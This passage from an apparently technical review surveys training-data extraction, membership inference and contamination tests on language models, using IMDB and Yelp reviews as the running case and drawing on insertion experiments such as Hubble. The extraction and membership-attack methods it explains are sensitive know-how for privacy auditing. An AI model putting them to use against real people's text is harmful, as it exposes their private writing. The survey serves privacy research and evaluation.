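| Model | Passage occurs once | 2 to 9 times | 10 or more times |
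|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, same corpus | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Comma's jump to nearly half rests on only 26 passages, so the true rate could easily be a third or two thirds. OLMo 3 shows a much weaker effect on a larger sample, so ten copies don't guarantee extraction. One possible reason for the difference is how many times each model was trained on its data. Comma trained for 2 trillion tokens on a corpus of about 464 billion, so a passage that occurs once in the corpus appeared in training more than four times on average.

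The figures for passages that occur only once may also be a little too high. Barmina and colleagues counted exact copies, so a software licence that differs from a thousand others only in the owner's name could count as occurring once. They also did not compare their results with results on similar text from outside the corpus, which would have shown how many continuations were predictable.

DFM Decoder's figures are almost the same as Comma's, despite its extra training on 30 billion tokens. A third of those tokens came from the original corpus, which may have helped the model retain what it had memorised. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning on private data may not overwrite what a model learned about the same texts in pretraining.

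Barmina and colleagues then replaced the prefixes with sentences that did not occur in the training data, and checked the outputs for any run of at least 50 tokens that matched any document in the corpus. Such a run appeared in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs with everyday sentences, 1.4% to 2.8% with sentences close in subject and style to the training data, and 9.0% to 13.6% with real prefixes. With real prefixes, most of the matches came from documents other than the one that supplied the prefix, so an attacker who starts with one reviewer's words may get another reviewer's text.

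With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained a long match. Most of the matching outputs that the researchers inspected were coding exercises or other code. Across the models, the text reproduced without a prompt was mainly boilerplate such as licences, templates and formulaic newspaper notices. However, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a passage whose first 50 tokens occurred only once in the corpus. Models can therefore reproduce rare text unprompted, but this is not a reliable way to find a particular review.

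### Asking GPT-4 for IMDB and Yelp reviews

None of this work focused on reviews. The best-known test on IMDB and Yelp is older and much smaller. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven datasets, including IMDB and Yelp Full. It used ten random texts from the training split of each dataset and ten from the test split, or from a validation split if the test labels were not public.

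For each review, they gave the model the opening and the label and asked for the rest. In the "guided" prompt, they named the dataset and the half the review came from, and asked for the text exactly as it appeared there. In the "general" prompt, they asked only for a continuation. They measured the overlap with the real continuation from 0 to 1 using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They also had GPT-4 and two human experts look for exact and near-exact matches. They counted a half of the dataset as contaminated if they found at least one exact match or two near-exact ones among its ten guided completions.

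| Model | Reviews | Overlap, general prompt | Overlap, guided prompt | Counted as contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | IMDB training | 0.14 | 0.24 | Yes, at least one exact match |
| GPT-4 | IMDB test | 0.16 | 0.16 | No |
| GPT-4 | Yelp training | 0.15 | 0.17 | No |
| GPT-4 | Yelp test | 0.15 | 0.16 | No |
| GPT-3.5 | IMDB training | 0.12 | 0.12 | No |
| GPT-3.5 | IMDB test | 0.13 | 0.14 | No |
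| GPT-3.5 | Yelp training | 0.13 | 0.16 | No |
| GPT-3.5 | Yelp test | 0.11 | 0.14 | No |

Golchin and Surdeanu concluded that GPT-4's pretraining data included the IMDB training half but not the test half. The exact match is decent evidence that GPT-4 had seen at least one IMDB review, but it would be better evidence if the rule set a minimum length for the continuation. The researchers cut reviews at the end of a randomly chosen sentence, so the remaining text could be short, and models are most likely to guess short continuations correctly.

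The conclusion about the test half is much weaker. The difference between one success in ten and none in ten could easily be due to chance. Both halves came from the same website, and Kurakin and colleagues found reviews from both in their imitation of GPT-2's corpus. The negative results for Yelp are also weak because the sample was small. If GPT-4 could reproduce a quarter of all Yelp reviews, a random sample of ten would still include none of those about 6% of the time. If it had trained on all of them but could reproduce only one in a hundred, a sample of ten would include none of the reproducible reviews about 90% of the time.

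The overlap scores are also weak evidence of contamination. They were used on the assumption that only contamination could explain a higher score for the guided prompt, but the word "Yelp" alone could raise the overlap because it prompts the model to write like a Yelp reviewer. For GPT-3.5 on Yelp, the increase was statistically significant, yet the human experts did not count either half as contaminated.

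Golchin and Surdeanu's own *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) provides the strongest evidence against the test. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on texts from datasets newer than the models, then used guided prompts to ask for 100 of those texts, and got back one or none. They also repeated the review test with 100 test reviews each from IMDB and Yelp, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reproduced none of them. GPT-4 would therefore be unlikely to complete more than about 3% of the test reviews when prompted this way, but the result is not evidence that the reviews were absent from its training data. They did not repeat the test on the IMDB training half, where they had found the match.

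They instead used a multiple-choice quiz, in which they showed the model a review along with three versions where GPT-4 had replaced some words with synonyms, and asked which one was in the dataset. The model could also answer "none". GPT-4 picked the original for up to 82 of the 100 IMDB reviews and 80 of the 100 Yelp reviews. GPT-3.5 picked it for 55 and 13, and Llama 2 for 14 and 16.

The two methods give 0% and about 80% for the same model and the same kind of review. Part of the gap exists because recognising a text is easier than writing it out. Commercial models may also have filters that stop them from printing copyrighted text but not from choosing an answer in a quiz. But the quiz could overstate exposure, since a model might pick the original only because the synonyms in the alternatives sound slightly off. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used an early version of the quiz on datasets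 in many languages, suggests that badly written alternatives may have distorted some of its results.

Golchin and Surdeanu checked for false alarms by giving GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 texts that the models had not trained on. The models picked the original at most 5 times in 100, which is good evidence that the quiz works for those two models. They report no such check for GPT-4, which had the highest scores and may have been good at spotting its own edits, since it had written the alternatives. A hundred Yelp reviews posted after GPT-4's training ended would have been a better control. Until someone runs that comparison, the 80% figure is reasonable grounds for suspecting that GPT-4 trained on many of these reviews, but a poor estimate of how many.

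*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites research that extracted near-verbatim passages of books from commercial models in public use. GPT-4's failure to reproduce reviews in 2023 therefore doesn't mean that commercial models are safe in general.

### A review posted once and a review copied everywhere

If a Yelp review that nobody has copied is included in a training corpus, the results for Comma and OLMo 3 suggest that a tester who prompts the model with the first 50 tokens would get the next 50 in between 0.2% and 0.9% of samples. Those averages include code and licences, so the rate for a restaurant review is probably lower. A stranger who doesn't have the opening would succeed even less often. The risk to an individual reviewer is small, but privacy guarantees are supposed to hold for everyone. If all 50,000 labelled IMDB reviews were in a corpus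 once each, the same rates would give between 100 and 450 successes from one attempt at each review.

Models are more likely to reproduce a review that many sites have copied. With ten or more copies, the reproduction rate was about 3% for OLMo 3 and close to half for Comma. Reviews in the IMDB dataset are especially likely to be duplicated because people copy the whole dataset at once. If a corpus contains 20 code repositories that each include the dataset, every review occurs at least 20 times, even those that hardly anyone read. Developers usually try to remove duplicates, but copies with different formatting can remain.

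The standard review datasets are an odd stand-in for private records. A doctor's letter normally exists in very few copies, none of them on the web, whereas researchers and students have copied IMDB reviews for years, which may be why a model can reproduce one. Yelp reviews outside the standard datasets are a closer match to private records, and reviews written after the model's training ended are closer still.

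## Testing statistically whether a text was in the training data

Training on a review may make a model give it a slightly higher probability, even if the model can't reproduce it. Membership inference tests for this increase. The tester computes a score from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a complete text, and classifies the text as training data if the score passes a threshold. Open models provide these probabilities, but many commercial services don't.

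### Loss and reference models

The simplest score is the loss, which is low when the model predicts the text well. For a text x of N tokens,

loss(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a low loss is weak evidence that a text was in the training data. It is weak because "great food, great service, will be back" has a low loss under any competent model, and a review full of slang and unusual dishes has a high loss even if the model trained on it.

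Some scores try to correct for how predictable the text is. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with the standard program zlib. The neighbourhood attack subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text. A more direct correction subtracts the loss under a reference model, which did not train on the text. If a review has a loss of 2.9 under the target model and 3.1 under the reference model, the difference of −0.2 suggests membership. A review made of stock phrases might have a loss of 1.5 under both models, in which case its low loss does not suggest membership.

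A suitable reference model is hard to find. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that developers collect whatever text they can find on the web, so their corpora overlap. If an IMDB review is in the training data of both the target and the reference model, both losses fall, and the difference between them no longer shows that the target model was trained on the review.

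### Min-K% Prob

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no second model. They assumed that an unseen text probably contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a training text contains fewer of them. Min-K% Prob therefore ignores the easy tokens and averages over E, the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

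Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E.

Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best. The review "The tacos were great but the horchata tasted like sunscreen" has ten words, so if each word is one token, E contains two. A model that never trained on the review might give "horchata" a probability of 0.01 and "sunscreen" 0.001. The score is the average of their logarithms, −4.6 and −6.9, which is about −5.8. The other eight words would not affect it. If training on the review raised the two probabilities to 0.02 and 0.01, the score would be about −4.3, so a threshold of −5 would separate the two cases. But a model that had trained on many other reviews of Mexican restaurants might also score above −5.

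### Measuring success

Researchers usually report AUC, the chance that a random training text scores above a random unseen one. AUC covers every threshold, including many that would wrongly label far too many unseen texts as training data. A second measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of unseen texts score above it, then measures the share of training texts that do, which would also be 1% if the test were guessing.

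Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high if few of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 reviews were in the training data and a test with that false-positive rate catches 10% of them. It would flag 20 reviews correctly and 998 wrongly.

### Detecting the date instead of membership

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on WikiMIA, a set they built from 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and 394 created after the start of 2023. The models they tested had trained on copies of Wikipedia from between those dates. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the loss. They also tried the method on IMDB reviews inserted into training data, so they knew which texts the model had trained on.

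The dates in WikiMIA guarantee that the newer pages were unseen, but they also make the two groups easy to tell apart without a language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on the words in the pages. It identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Just looking for dates in the text identified 52.3%. Their "blind" methods beat the best published attacks on all eight evaluation sets. One set compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, and the vocabulary differed somewhat even between those two months.

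In a control experiment, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024, *LLM Dataset Inference*) replaced WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia text held out from the Pythia models' training data. Pythia had trained on neither this text nor WikiMIA's newer pages, yet Min-K% Prob still separated the two with an AUC of 0.7.

Duan and colleagues show that an attack's measured success depends heavily on the choice of non-members. They tested five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, taking members and non-members from the training and test portions of The Pile. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 except on computer code. On Wikipedia text, the reference-model attack had an AUC of 0.579 against the largest model. This rose to 0.796 when they used Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards as the non-members.

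In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers and sorted the assumptions behind their detection methods into eight groups. They tested three of these assumptions and found that detectors based on them did no better than guessing on pretraining data. For example, some methods conclude that a text was in the training data if the model prefers it to a copy with synonyms substituted. As with Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz, the model may prefer the original because the synonyms sound wrong.

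Removing duplicates carelessly can also make members and non-members differ. Researchers sometimes delete any non-member that overlaps with the training data, which leaves unusually distinctive non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using models whose developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Texts used before a checkpoint are members for that checkpoint, and texts used after it are non-members. Blind classifiers got AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505 on the benchmark's split of The Pile, so the two groups were alike. Six attacks on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters got AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513, none significantly above chance.

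A test that compared the 2011 IMDB dataset with recent IMDB reviews would have the same flaw as WikiMIA, because the film titles alone would identify the newer reviews. A high AUC would therefore be weak evidence that the model had trained on the older ones.

### Attacks that train their own comparison models

The attacks above might have failed because they were weak, or because training leaves too little trace to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined this question using LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

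LiRA starts with a pool of texts twice the size of the training set. The attacker trains many comparison models, each on a different random half of the pool, so about half of them train on each text. For each text, the attacker records the loss under the models that trained on it and under those that didn't, which gives two distributions. The score is the ratio of the probabilities of the target model's loss under these two distributions. This corrects for how hard each text is to predict.

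Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 comparison models for each LiRA attack. When the target model had trained on each text once, with about 20 tokens of data per parameter, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. LiRA clearly beat guessing, which scores 0.5, so training on a text does have a detectable effect, but these results are modest for an attack that no ordinary outsider could afford.

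The attack worked better on models that had trained on the same data more times. Its AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model that trained once on its full dataset, and 0.744 against one that trained twice on half the data. Against a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

Many predictions for individual texts could flip from member to non-member if the researchers changed only the order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members, and the model was very unlikely to reproduce any of them. For the easiest of these to extract, an attacker who already had the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50.

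### A coin flip for each document

The best recent evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's main training, starting from a model that had already trained on about 4 trillion. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into the training data. The developers' model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as an almost exact "twin" for comparison.

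The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document in each pair inserted once into the training data. Training on a document raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average, relative to its held-out partner. Over a 100-token review, that would multiply the whole text's probability by about nine. The effect appeared in 85.4% of pairs, but it was small compared with the differences between documents.

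| Score | What the tester needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Token probabilities | 0.519 |
| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities | 0.527 |
| Loss compared with an earlier checkpoint | A checkpoint from before this training stage | 0.603 |
| Loss compared with a retrained model | The training recipe and data | 0.745 |
| Loss compared with the twin | The same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 |

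The test had an AUC of 0.767, but with a single threshold for all documents it identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined version that accounted for the noise in each document's score identified 8.8%.

Reviews may be easier to detect than these averages suggest. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, are short and often formulaic, like many reviews. With a separate threshold for these posts, the comparison with the twin detected 52% of them. But a twin is available only in such an experiment, and the threshold was based on only a few posts.

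Texts repeated in the training data are also much easier to detect. The share of scientific papers detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of repeats.

Banaei and colleagues also found that training on scientific papers raised the probabilities the model assigned to other scientific papers it had never seen. This increase was nearly twice the effect of training on a particular paper. Similarly, a model trained on many Yelp reviews will assign higher probabilities to all Yelp reviews. A tester who sees these higher probabilities and has no comparable unseen reviews could easily conclude that the model trained on a specific dataset when it didn't.

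### Why a dataset is easier to detect than a review

Averaging over many texts reduces the noise. In Banaei and colleagues' matched pairs, the average effect was 0.0221 on the log-probability scale and the standard deviation between pairs was 0.0309, so the expected effect in a single pair is smaller than the noise. Averaging over 13 pairs divides the noise by the square root of 13, which makes the effect about 2.6 times as large as the noise. Thirteen pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With only the earlier checkpoint for comparison, the same test needed 87 pairs.

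Much weaker scores can work if the dataset is large enough. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 0.519 would require about 2,700 members and 2,700 non-members for the same reliability. The IMDB training half has 25,000 reviews.

These calculations assume that the model trained on every text in the suspected set. If it trained on a tenth of them, the average effect would be a tenth as large, and the test would need 100 times as many pairs, or 1,300 instead of 13. Kurakin and colleagues found 0.27% of the labelled IMDB reviews in their imitation of GPT-2's corpus. At that rate, even a test with a perfect twin would need about 1.8 million pairs. Tests on whole datasets are good at detecting when a developer used most of one, but they would miss a few hundred scattered reviews.

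Maini and colleagues turned this idea into a method called dataset inference. The tester needs a suspect set of texts and a comparable set that the language model can't have seen, and splits both in two. The tester computes 52 membership scores for each text in the first parts and fits a linear model to learn which scores separate the sets. The tester then applies the linear model to the second parts and uses a t-test to check whether the two sets' average results differ. Using separate texts for fitting and testing prevents chance patterns in the first parts from counting as evidence.

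The method distinguished Pythia's training text from held-out text in all 20 parts of The Pile, with p-values below 0.1. It gave no false positives when both sets were held-out text. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts, and 1,000 were enough for all of them.

This test is difficult to apply to the standard review datasets because the unseen set must be private. The IMDB test half, the obvious comparison for the training half, has been public for just as long. If a model had trained on both halves, the statistical test would probably find no difference between them, and the dataset would appear not to have been in the model's training data. IMDB reviews are also not fully independent, since up to 30 concern the same film, so 1,000 reviews provide less evidence than the t-test assumes.

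An unsuitable comparison set can also produce confident false positives. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen scientific papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Using more texts would not have helped, because averaging doesn't remove a difference between the groups.

Some methods work without token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on part of the suspected dataset and measuring how much its output on the rest changes. The output changes more if the model had already trained on the dataset. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes another such method but excludes models that trained on fewer than half of the texts, so it could be unsuitable for review sets that were only partly in the training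 data.

### Checking whether the model knows the order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't require unseen texts. If the examples in a dataset file are in an arbitrary order, a model that never trained on the file should have no systematic tendency to give that order a higher probability than any other. A model that did train on it may do so.

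The tester divides the file into blocks of neighbouring examples. For each block, the tester computes the log-probability of the examples in their original order and subtracts the average over many random orders. The tester then uses a t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero. With enough blocks, the chance of a false alarm is close to the level the tester chose.

Oren and colleagues planted test sets, most of about 1,000 examples, in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their method reliably detected sets that occurred ten or more times, and sometimes one that occurred only twice. They found little evidence of contamination in four public models. But *MEGAVERSE* applied the method to models with 7 billion parameters and found evidence of contamination for several multilingual datasets at a significance level of 0.001.

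The test can detect training on a copy of a review dataset file, such as one in a code repository, but not on reviews that a developer collected from IMDB or Yelp pages, where they appear in a different order. It also requires the order in the file to be arbitrary. If a file groups reviews of the same film, each review helps the model predict the next, so shuffling them lowers the probability the model assigns to the text even if it has never seen the file. A tester would have to check for such grouping before trusting a positive result.

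### What a near-chance result means for IMDB and Yelp

Suppose a researcher runs Min-K% Prob on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 1,000 well-matched unseen ones, and gets an AUC of 0.51. With samples of this size, the standard error is about 0.013, so the researcher couldn't confidently distinguish 0.51 from chance. But this doesn't show that the Yelp reviews were absent from the training data. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the method got only 0.527 even though the model had certainly trained on the documents. Yelp reviews posted once would probably give a near-chance result whether or not the model had trained on them. The result would be more informative for IMDB reviews with many copies, because repeated exposure should have left a stronger trace.

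An AUC near 0.5 also doesn't show that the reviews are safe. If a model had memorised ten of 25,000 reviews word for word and nothing of the others, the AUC would rise by only about 0.0002, so the average would hide the risk to the most exposed people. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that tests on ordinary text can underestimate the worst case. In one fine-tuned model, a simple loss test detected 49.6% of the planted sequences they had designed to be easy to memorise, compared with 4.2% of sequences that followed an earlier design.

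Defining membership as an exact match can also hide a leak. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in training texts with a random one, the attacks they tested almost always classified the altered texts as non-members, though these still contained nearly all the original information. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), which proposes another detection score, calls exact membership "a blurred target" for a similar reason.

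### Non-members that the model has already seen

Membership tests have another problem when researchers use them to check a private fine-tuning method. They typically fine-tune a pretrained model on some IMDB reviews and use others as non-members. The fine-tuning set excludes these other reviews, but the pretraining corpus may contain both groups.

In that case, an AUC of 0.5 shows at most that the test found no trace of fine-tuning, and the model may still have retained a lot about both groups from pretraining. Using the model from before fine-tuning as the reference has the same limitation, because the subtraction removes whatever pretraining contributed. This comparison is suitable for checking a differentially private fine-tuning step, since DP limits how well any attack can detect what that step added, but it doesn't show whether someone could detect from the finished model that it was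 trained on a particular reviewer's text.

A new exposure to a text can be detectable even if the model has trained on that text before. Banaei and colleagues inserted some Wikipedia pages that OLMo 2 had already trained on, and the comparison with the twin detected the new exposure with an AUC of 0.957. The AUC was 0.900 for one group of previously unseen Wikipedia pages.

A membership-inference attack can make a harmless fine-tuning method appear to leak its training data if the model had already seen more of the members than the non-members. FLAN's developers tuned it on reviews from the IMDB training half and kept the test half for evaluation. If a researcher then fine-tuned FLAN on the training half and used the test half as non-members, the model might already give higher probabilities to the training half, so the attack could succeed even if the new fine-tuning had no effect.

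Running the attack on the model before fine-tuning would expose this problem, since the AUC should be close to 0.5 if the two groups are comparable. Researchers can also prevent the problem by taking all the reviews from one half and randomly choosing which ones to use for fine-tuning. Reviews from either group may still have been in the model's original training data, however. To rule that out, both groups would have to consist of reviews written after that data was collected.

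## Experiments that insert known text into training

Researchers studying an existing model often can't tell how many times it trained on a text or find comparable texts it hasn't seen. They can avoid both problems by inserting texts into the training data themselves. They choose the texts, the number of copies and the point in training, and they can train a twin model on the same data without the insertions. If they choose the texts at random, any consistent difference between inserted and held-out texts comes from the training. Banaei and colleagues' coin-flip experiment worked this way, mostly with single copies. Other experiments have varied the number of copies, the timing, and whether the text came with its label. The main drawback is the cost of training, which keeps most of these models far smaller than commercial ones.

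### Hubble: copies, corpus size and timing

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained eight main models, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus size (100 or 500 billion tokens), and training with or without inserted texts. They inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs, and test questions with answers. For most of these sets, they randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with these texts from the web corpus so that the counts would be accurate. The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and did not harm the models' general abilities.

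With the same number of copies of a text, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every test when it trained on the larger corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to memorise a text.

They then tested whether the loss could separate inserted passages from held-out ones. These are the AUCs for passages from little-read books, with models trained on 500 billion tokens:

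| Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, with insertions | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 1 billion parameters, with insertions | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| 8 billion parameters, without insertions | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |

The last row shows why a twin is useful. The AUC of 0.539 for a single copy would, on its own, be weak evidence of memorisation. The twin scored 0.522 on the same passages without training on them, so more than half of the apparent effect was due to chance differences between the groups. At 64 copies, the larger model clearly memorised the passages. The first column applies to a Yelp review that nobody has copied, while the fourth could apply to an IMDB review that occurs in dozens of code repositories.

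Six more models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, received the inserted texts during only part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised them more than one that received them throughout. Wei, Godbole and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training, though they describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model retains. For example, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss of one 8-billion-parameter model, but its ability to reproduce such passages exactly began to improve only at 16 copies.

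### Hubble: names, paraphrases and deletion

Of these texts, the biographies most resemble private records. Most were invented, with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who had the text leading up to a detail could almost always recover that detail from the 8-billion-parameter model. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

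In another run, the researchers replaced the exact copies with paraphrases that kept all the facts. An attacker who knew everything else about a person and chose the missing detail from a list was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for exact copies. But when the attacker had only the name and the text had been repeated many times, the larger model leaked more after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. A privacy method that rewords a review but keeps its facts may therefore give little protection if someone later trains a model on several of the rewrites.

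The chat logs had randomly assigned usernames. The researchers tested whether a model could match a username to a description of the person that was not in the training data. Given a description and ten usernames, the best model chose correctly 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. It did little better than chance when matching a username to a description. Review sites also print usernames next to reviews, so a model could learn a weak link between a reviewer's username and their habits or tastes, at least for reviews with many copies.

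Wei, Godbole and colleagues tried three "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model so that it forgets chosen texts. All three also damaged the model's memory of similar texts that it was supposed to keep.

### IMDB reviews inserted into LLaMA

Shi and colleagues, who proposed Min-K% Prob, inserted 200 IMDB reviews, along with examples from several question-answering datasets, at random positions in web text from RedPajama. They then trained LLaMA 7B, an existing open model, for one pass over the resulting 27 million tokens, and tested whether they could tell the inserted reviews from 200 others.

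Min-K% Prob and the plain loss distinguished the inserted reviews from the others almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.97. At a 5% false-positive rate, Min-K% Prob identified 83% of the inserted reviews. These results are far better than those for single exposures during ordinary pretraining, and the training set-up probably explains most of the difference. The reviews came at the very end of LLaMA's training, in a tiny corpus, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was high. With a learning rate ten times lower, the AUC fell to 0.76. The experiment is therefore closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining. As in other fine-tuning tests, LLaMA might already have been trained on reviews from either group.

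Detection became easier when Shi and colleagues inserted more copies. It also became easier when they added web text around the same examples, increasing the total from 0.17 million to 26 million tokens, although one would expect the extra text to dilute the examples. They suggest that dataset examples stand out more when there is more web text, and that models remember unusual texts better. When they tested this by inserting news articles among other news articles, detection became harder as the corpus grew.

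A Yelp review on a page full of Yelp reviews is more like the news articles. The increase with corpus size probably doesn't continue at the scale of real pretraining, since Hubble found the opposite with corpora thousands of times larger.

Inserting reviews into training did not clearly raise the model's accuracy on them. At the higher learning rate, the model classified 89% of the inserted reviews correctly, compared with 90% of the held-out reviews. At the lower rate the figures were 92% and 89%, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 reviews in each group. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, accuracy at the higher rate was 56% for inserted questions and 33% for the others. Sentiment accuracy alone would not have shown that the model had trained on the inserted reviews, even though a simple test could pick out most of them.

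### Text alone and text with its label

Earlier experiments had found that models can memorise labels without benefiting from them. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled sentences from film reviews. They included one part of the test set in this training text and held out another. They defined memorisation as the difference in accuracy between the two parts when the pretrained model filled in a hidden label, and exploitation as the same difference after fine-tuning the model to classify the sentences.

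With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of each sentence, memorisation was 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 600 million tokens and 100 copies, memorisation was still 15 points but exploitation was below 1, so the smaller BERT model retained some labels but made almost no use of them. In a larger BERT model, exploitation rose slightly, by up to 2 to 4 points, as the amount of Wikipedia text grew. Every inserted sentence had its label attached, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the text.

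Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, compared exposure to test texts alone with exposure to the texts and their answers. They trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The training data included the test texts alone for one version, the texts with a prompt and the correct answer for another, and neither for a third. Accuracy on film-review sentences was 48.3% without exposure, 54.9% with the text alone and 51.0% with the text, prompt and answer.

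About 56% of the sentences were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three models. The models couldn't do the task, and the differences between their scores may only reflect which answer each one gave more often, so they don't show that text helps more than labels. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the scores rose in the expected order, from 9.1 to 9.8 with the text and 11.5 with the answers.

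Jiang and colleagues also found that scores on several tasks peaked at around ten copies and then fell, though they note that this may not hold generally. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found no such fall in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, where they inserted multiple-choice questions with their answers. A model of the same size scored 42% on unseen questions, 48% on questions it had seen four times and 96% on those it had seen 144 times.

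Translation provides a better comparison between partial and full exposure. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They inserted the original sentences from a translation test, the translations, or both. They measured the effect in BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale. Inserting both raised scores by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Inserting only the originals or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects, and the extra gain compared with results on a newer test that they had not inserted was negligible.

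By analogy, training on a review without its label should inflate a classifier's accuracy very little, though including the label could inflate it more. The effect is probably smaller for sentiment than for translation, because a good model already labels most reviews correctly and would improve little by memorising the labels.

Review sites usually print a star rating next to the text, so ordinary web pages can supply a kind of label, but what a model memorises in one form often fails to transfer to another. Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, in multiple-choice form and then tested models on the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, inserted up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test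 into the training data of small models. At around 100 copies, scores were near the maximum, but rewording the problems lowered them to the level of models that had not been trained on the test. A rating of 8/10 on a web page may therefore be of little help to a model that has to answer "positive". By contrast, a copy of the dataset in a code repository, or an instruction-tuning example, has the label in almost the form that a test requires.

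Labels matter much less for privacy than for accuracy. If a training corpus contains the reviews without their labels, a researcher may have good reason to trust the accuracy figure but not the privacy claim, because the model may still retain the reviewers' words.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that random sampling disrupts memorised answers. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in the most heavily exposed models. Scores fell most for long answers, since one wrong token can cause errors in the tokens after it. A paraphrasing method that samples at a high temperature is therefore less likely to reproduce a long memorised review in any one output.

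### Forgetting

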